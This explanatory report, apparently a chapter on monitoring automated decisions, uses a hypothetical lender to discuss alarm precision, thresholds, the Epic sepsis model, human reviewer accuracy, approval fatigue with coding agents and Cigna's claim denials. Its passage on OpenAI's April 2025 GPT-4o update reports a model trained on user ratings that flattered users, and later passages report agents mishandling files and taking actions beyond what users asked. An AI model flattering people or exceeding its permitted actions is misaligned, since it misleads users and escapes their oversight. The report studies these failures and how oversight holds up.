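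The lender has even less access to the model's internals, because a monitor that reads activations has to run on the same servers as the model. Its vendor could run one and send the alarms to the lender's dashboard. But the lender couldn't inspect the monitor either, so it would need cases with known answers to find out how often the alarms were right. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers report changes in how well others can oversee their models, and invest in newer techniques as a fallback. When negotiating a contract, a customer can ask for those reports and for notice of any update that makes an existing monitor less reliable.

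## Setting alarms: base rates, thresholds and misleading targets

How often an alarm is right depends on both how good the monitor is and how common the problem is. Suppose 500 of the lender's 100,000 decisions in a month are seriously wrong, and a monitor catches 80 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
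| Sound | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,375 | 94,625 | 100,000 |

Alarm precision is the share of alarms that point to a real problem. Here it is 400 out of 5,375, or 7.4 percent. The general formula is:

precision = (b × s) / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

The base rate b is the share of all decisions that are wrong (0.005), the sensitivity s is the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags (0.80), and f is the share of sound decisions that it flags (0.05). The monitor classifies 95 percent of decisions correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, although 93 percent of its alarms are false.

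Even if the alarm caught every error, precision would rise only to 9.1 percent. Halving the share of sound decisions that it flags would raise precision to 13.9 percent, and that share would have to fall to 0.4 percent for half of the alarms to be real. The alarms are still useful, because a flagged decision is 15 times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

A monitor's precision can also be much higher in a test than in live use. When the lender tested its model judge on agent traces, 4 percent of the traces contained a forbidden waiver, and 43 percent of the judge's flags were right. If only 0.5 percent of live traces contain one, about 8 percent of the same judge's flags will be right.

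Computer security has had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one centre where only about one in every 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors return a score, and the organisation chooses the score at which an alarm goes off. The lender's monitor might perform as follows at three settings:

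| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 498 | 33% | 250 |
| Medium | 400 | 4,975 | 7.4% | 100 |
| Low | 475 | 19,900 | 2.3% | 25 |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold catches 150 more errors but adds about 4,630 alarms, or 31 for each extra error caught. Moving from medium to low adds 200 alarms for each extra error. If checking an alarm costs €5, the lender pays about €155 per extra error in the first step and €1,000 in the second. The medium threshold therefore makes sense if a missed error costs the lender and the applicant between those amounts. Copying a threshold from another organisation, or using a conventional cut-off for drift, ignores these costs.

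Another approach starts from the number of alarms people can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for AI in intensive care, recommends that developers agree an alert budget with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, the software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day. If 5 percent of the 120 daily scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and at a precision of 20 percent about five of them need no action. A team that will accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, needs a model that flags no more than 1.7 percent of scores.

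A budget limits the staff's workload but not the number of missed cases. If the lender can check only 750 alarms a month, it has to use the high threshold and miss half of the serious errors, unless it finds a better monitor or more reviewers.

Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted thresholds that trigger a review or a correction, but Rao and colleagues report that some were unsure what their organisations planned to do after finding an anomaly.

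### Watching 40 indicators at once

Alarms on summary figures, such as the approval share, become less reliable as their number grows. Suppose the lender's dashboard runs 40 independent tests a day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm that day is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰ = 33 percent

Over a 30-day month, the lender should expect about 12 false alarms. If it runs every test separately for ten groups of customers, it has 400 tests and a 98 percent chance of at least one false alarm each day.

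In practice, many indicators rise and fall together, as the average score and the approval share tend to do. The daily chance of a false alarm is therefore lower than 33 percent, but false alarms often arrive several at a time, which can make them look more convincing.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm at 1 percent or less, the lender would run each of its 40 tests at the 0.025 percent level. The correction also works for overlapping indicators, but it makes every test less sensitive. If a fault raised the approval share by 2.6 percentage points, about three times its usual day-to-day variation, a test at the 1 percent level would have a 66 percent chance of detecting it on the first day, compared with 25 percent for the corrected test. If the fault persisted,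 the corrected test would have a 77 percent chance of detecting it within five days, during which the lender would process about 16,500 applications.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, for example to 10 percent. The software sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, and so on in steps of 0.0025. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and raises an alarm for that indicator and all those before it. Suppose one data error disturbs five indicators, with p-values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011, and the other 35 look normal. The procedure flags all five. The Bonferroni correction at the 1 percent level flags none, because even the smallest p-value is above 0.00025. In return, the lender has to accept more false alarms. If the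 tests are independent, this setting has a 10 percent chance of producing at least one on a day when nothing is wrong.

The lender could also keep the 1 percent level but raise an alarm only when the same indicator crosses its threshold on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, this rule raises a false alarm on about 0.4 percent of days across all 40 indicators. The 2.6-point fault has a 44 percent chance of triggering the alarm by the second day, about the same as with the Bonferroni correction. However, even a much larger fault that would have been obvious on the first day can't trigger the alarm until the second.

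### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases, also raised many false alarms. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that it flagged 6,971 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 18 percent of the total. Only 843 of these were among the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, so its precision was 12 percent. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to assess eight patients to find one case.

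This precision is higher than the 7.4 percent of the lender's monitor, although Epic's model was a much weaker detector. Sepsis was about 13 times as common among the patients as serious errors are among the lender's decisions. An alert from Epic's model less than doubled the probability of sepsis, while a flag from the lender's monitor multiplies the probability of an error by 15. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare monitors that look for problems with different base rates.

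Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC here is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, team member Karandeep Singh attributes the gap to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, so the model learned partly to predict what clinicians had already recognised.

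Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. They set the threshold at each of four health systems so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

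| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version had a precision of 7 to 14 percent. MetroHealth wrongly flagged a much smaller share of patients than Oregon did, but its precision was lower because its base rate of sepsis was lower. Thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

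The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also depended partly on whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may have prompted them to do.

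Precision per patient also understates how many false alerts staff see, because the model updates its score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. When they counted each stay once, precision was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, it was 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

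Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In the study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts, and recommended muting. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, triggered pauses that blocked later alerts closer to its onset. A hospital that tries muting should count the cases it misses as well as the alerts it avoids.

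### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many alarms that need no action. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the alerts in their record systems. Some alerts had become "part of the furniture", and the doctors no longer noticed them. They recognised others by a title or colour and closed them without reading further. A mistake or a change of role could break the habit, but it usually came back. The doctors found some alerts useful as quick reminders even though they closed them at once, so a fast click does not prove that an alert had no effect.

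*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 76 percent of physicians surveyed found alerts helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by their number and 55 percent admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and found no significant change in what physicians prescribed. This suggests that those alerts had little influence, though they may have had a small effect.

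People do respond to some alarms. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent, and reminders stopped 1 percent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the figures do not show how much of the difference came from the level itself. Still, 52,146 reminders are a lot of interruptions for 517 stopped prescriptions.

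Security analysts often respond by writing blanket rules to suppress alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign, according to Ndichu and colleagues. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied the exclusions added to rules in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Over nine years, the maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions are still in force three years later. Some of these may still be justified, but each one stops a rule from raising an alarm in certain circumstances.

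The lender could create the same kind of gap. Suppose its partner website runs a promotion every December that raises the approval share, and an analyst excludes the website from the alarm to stop the yearly false alert. If the website later starts sending annual income in the monthly income field, no alarm will sound. An expiry date on the exclusion would force someone to reconsider it.

### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

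Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. If the lender's managers set the monitoring team a target for alarm precision, the team can raise precision from 7.4 to 33 percent just by choosing the high threshold, but missed errors then rise from 100 to 250 a month. A target for closing alarms quickly would reward people for closing them unread.

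The managers would probably not notice the extra missed errors. Precision is easy to calculate because someone checks every alarm, but finding missed errors requires also checking decisions the monitor did not flag. At the medium threshold, about one in 950 unflagged decisions is seriously wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one error on average. The lender would need to check many thousands to estimate the number of missed errors reliably.

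The streetlight effect is the tendency to look where data are easy to get. The name comes from a joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. A dashboard can report the response time of the lender's scoring service every second, but repayment data take years to arrive. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants named both Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect as major challenges in choosing what to monitor.

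### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, a serious fault that its tests and user ratings had failed to reveal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

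During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

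Before release, the company had four kinds of evidence:

- Offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, with some checks of answers on topics such as suicide and health.
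- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

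OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge whether the model had improved. If users reward flattery, this training makes the model more flattering, and the resulting higher ratings look like progress. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

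The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

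A tester's unease is an alarm, but OpenAI does not state in its account how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they doubt most updates, blocking every update they doubt would stop many good releases. The company could instead have treated the doubts as a reason to investigate, for example by giving the old and new versions the same bad ideas and counting how often each praised them.

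## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

After a monitor flags a decision, most organisations rely on a person to judge whether the model was wrong. At the medium alarm threshold, the lender's monitor flags 5,375 decisions a month, and 400 of them are seriously wrong. Human review helps only if the reviewers recognise and change most of those 400 and leave nearly all of the other 4,975 alone.

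To catch an error, a reviewer usually needs information that the model lacked or misread. If she sees only the application form and a score of 580, she has little basis for questioning the model's answer. She also needs time. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the lender's flagged cases would take about 900 hours a month, or roughly six full-time employees. She must also have enough skill to recognize a sound decision and be willing to disagree with the model.

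Her employer must also let her act on that disagreement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), likewise questions the assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system.

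### Recognising errors or rejecting more

Signal detection theory applies to people as well as to model judges: a higher d′ means that a reviewer is better at telling wrong decisions from sound ones, and a lower c means that she rejects more readily. Suppose two reviewers each check a month of the lender's flagged cases:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that she changes | 60% | 75% |
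| Sound decisions that she changes | 20% | 34% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Errors fixed, out of 400 | 240 | 300 |
| Sound decisions spoiled, out of 4,975 | 995 | about 1,690 |

Reviewer B is no better than reviewer A at recognising errors. She fixes more of them because she changes more decisions, both wrong and sound. If spoiling a sound decision does as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, both reviewers do more harm than good overall. To break even while fixing 240 errors, reviewer A would have to change fewer than 5 percent of the sound decisions.

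A dashboard that tracks only the override rate would not show this. Reviewer A overrides 23 percent of the cases she sees. Someone who overrode 23 percent at random would have the same rate, but would fix only 92 errors and overturn about 1,140 sound decisions.

### A trial with 2,784 participants

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a large randomised trial of how people check AI suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

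Participants judged about two thirds of the values correctly. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57 percent. How often they caught an error depended heavily on what kind it was:

- They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits.
- They caught about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught 31 percent of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions, although a summary of those definitions appeared on every screen.

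Only 21 percent of participants accepted one correct value, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from electricity. The lender should expect a similar pattern. Most reviewers would spot a monthly income of €38,000 on a cashier's application, but far fewer would notice that the model had misapplied a rule about self-employed income.

The researchers also varied three conditions at random. In one, half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. This made them reject fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent against 66), but the difference disappeared in the statistical model. The extra work therefore mainly changed how readily participants rejected values (c). Requiring reviewers to give a reason for every override, but not for every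 approval, may have the same effect.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the task's difficulty may have limited performance more than effort did, though the bonus was only £0.75. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered questions about these. The more sceptical ones were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct values. Rejecting readily raises accuracy when more than half of the values are wrong, as they were in this trial, so the result does not establish that sceptics are better at recognising errors. On the trial's seven tables, reviewer B, who rejects more readily, would score 71 percent and reviewer A 69.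 On the lender's flagged cases, where only 7.4 percent are wrong, B would score 67 percent and A 79. A lender that hired sceptics because of this trial might then see more decisions spoiled.

### Professionals and a discriminatory model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professional judgement protects against a model that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

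Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. About a third of them decided without a model, a third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected each grade.

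The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Without a model, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

This happened although they did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model's advice, rather than automation bias. A weak influence in a consistent direction can still change who gets hired overall, even if most individual choices look independent.

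The experiment gave participants a reason to follow the discriminatory model, because most would have earned more by following either model's advice than they did by making their own choices. It therefore tested whether people would disagree with a model when doing so could mean earning less. That is fairly realistic, since a bank employee also has targets to meet. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, so they could not judge themselves or the model.

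### When people improve on the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

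The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team of researchers used the same experimental design for different tasks and got both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
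| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the model. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also cannot tell which of the model's answers to override.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for and read the papers, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

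Whether a reviewer can help depends on which cases she gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer working alone would get 200 wrong. If her 200 include all of the model's 100, she cannot correct any of them. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she would get about 80 of those 100 right on her own, although she would still have to know when to prefer her own answer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses this mathematically. It also reports that, in real forecasting tasks, current models do not naturally make the kind of errors that would let people improve on them, and that prompting the models to err differently had little effect.

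Reviewers also have to weigh the model's answer properly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. But a radiologist and a model reading the same scan can mistake the same shadow for a tumour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

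Where people improved on the model, they were better at the task than the model or did a part of it that the model did not do. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their small average gain could be due to chance, but a division of labour was also associated with better results in the 2026 analysis. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than for decisions, perhaps because people could supply the idea while the AI filled in routine parts.

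A lender's reviewer who sees the same form as the model is probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. But if she can phone the applicant and learn that he started a better-paid job last week, she has information the model could not have used. A comparison of average accuracy may also undervalue her, because it counts a rare, very costly error the same as any other.

### Explanations and the order of judging

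The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that showing people neither an explanation nor the model's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answer. That comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. It also measures improvement over people working alone, so it does not show that explanations enable reviewers to outperform the model.

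In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see from the generic model's grades that being a woman counted against an applicant, but they still followed that model as often as the fair one. An explanation can reveal that a model used an objectionable factor, but that may not be enough, because the reviewer still has to decide what to do about it.

An explanation is most useful when it points to something easy to check, such as an income figure that a reviewer can compare with a payslip. If a panel shows that postcode lowered the score by eight points, the reviewer still does not know whether the applicant would repay, and finding out could take years.

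*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Asking reviewers to decide first should weaken this effect. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

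So deciding first made these radiologists more independent. It changed c, but the experiment gives no sign that it improved their discernment (d′). An independent first answer is still somewhat useful to an overseer. A reviewer's agreement adds little evidence that the refusal was right if she has already seen the score of 580, but it adds more if she reached the same conclusion without seeing the score.

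### Approving an agent's actions

Agents often ask for permission before they act, so a person may have to judge dozens of small steps in a session. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to these requests, as people with alarm fatigue do with alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes.

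A 97 percent approval rate could mean that users are careless or that most of the actions are safe. Measuring their attention requires a case with a known answer, so Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

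An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It caught all but six of the 143 that people had refused. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier, so it has an interest in them. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where losing a file would not have hurt them. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, not how many safe ones, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. But even if people working on their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

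*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts would make people more careful. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group reviewed each action individually and let through about 40 percent of the seven excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules, such as always or never allowing the agent to spend money. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60 percent of the excessive actions went ahead.

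The rules themselves caused few of these failures. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot show why this group approved more. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Reducing the number of prompts by 40 percent did not make people review them more closely.

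Some prompts also lack information a careful person would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

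Experienced users have developed other ways to supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found the code hard to review, so some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That saves time but misses any fault the tests do not cover. The study relies on developers' own accounts and did not measure how many errors they caught.

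### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People need attention, knowledge of the situation and skill in the task to supervise an agent. They build and keep that skill by doing the work, which the agent now does for them. Long runs of routine approvals also teach them to rely on quick judgements. When the agent makes a serious mistake, the person who has to step in is out of practice and does not know what has been happening. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train models on human feedback, so careless approval could also make later models worse.

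Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about people who use AI to do a task rather than people who check its work. The best-known evidence of skill loss in experts also concerns people who use AI to do a task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

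A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, and these were experienced doctors. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The centres also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp and looked less carefully without it. The study supports the claim that using AI can weaken unaided performance, but it did not test whether the doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

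In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from 17 to 5 percent within a single session, which is too fast for a loss of skill and looks more like fading attention. But even early in a session, they approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so preventing the decline would not have made them reliable.

Experience may also make people better supervisors in some respects. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent in 9 percent of steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and intervene when something looks wrong, or they may interrupt more only because they approve fewer actions beforehand. The figures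 do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Few studies follow the same reviewers for months, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results do not cover long-term effects on skill. An organisation that sees its reviewers catching fewer errors therefore has to find out for itself whether they are tired or out of practice. A break may restore a loan officer's attention, but if she has spent two years only approving a model's decisions, she may need to assess some applications herself.

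## Organising human review for large volumes

At ten minutes a case, reviewing all of the lender's 100,000 monthly decisions would take 16,667 hours, which is the work of 119 full-time staff if each spends 140 hours a month on reviews. Reviewing only the 5,375 decisions that the monitor flags at its medium threshold would take 6.4 staff. A lender that cannot afford 119 reviewers has to either select which decisions people review or make each review too short to be of much use.

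### 1.2 seconds per case

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's illness is not on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, which would have required nearly 180 full-time doctors over the same two months.

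Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One described submitting 50 in ten seconds. PxDx is a simple matching rule, not a black box, so the doctors could have known exactly why it rejected a claim. But they lacked the information about the patient that they needed to judge whether the rule fitted the case.

Proper review would also have removed much of the financial reason for the denials. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would block more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was roughly $135 per claim, less than the cost of processing an ordinary denial.

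Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that doctors can reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care.

Patients filed a class action in California in July 2023. A judge let part of it proceed in March 2025, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge agreed with Cigna that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this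 as a wider obstacle, because patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides were still taking evidence from witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

Cigna monitored its reviewers for speed. Its doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A later ProPublica investigation, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP, describes dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well in that time.

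### Choosing which cases people see

Most organisations send reviewers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest or where a mistake would do the most harm. These two criteria can conflict. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a lender wrongly refused a small loan, at a cost of €200 to the applicant, and a 2 percent chance that it wrongly refused a mortgage, at a cost of €20,000. The expected harm is €20 for the loan and €400 for the mortgage, so reviewers should check the mortgage first, even though that refusal is less likely to be wrong.

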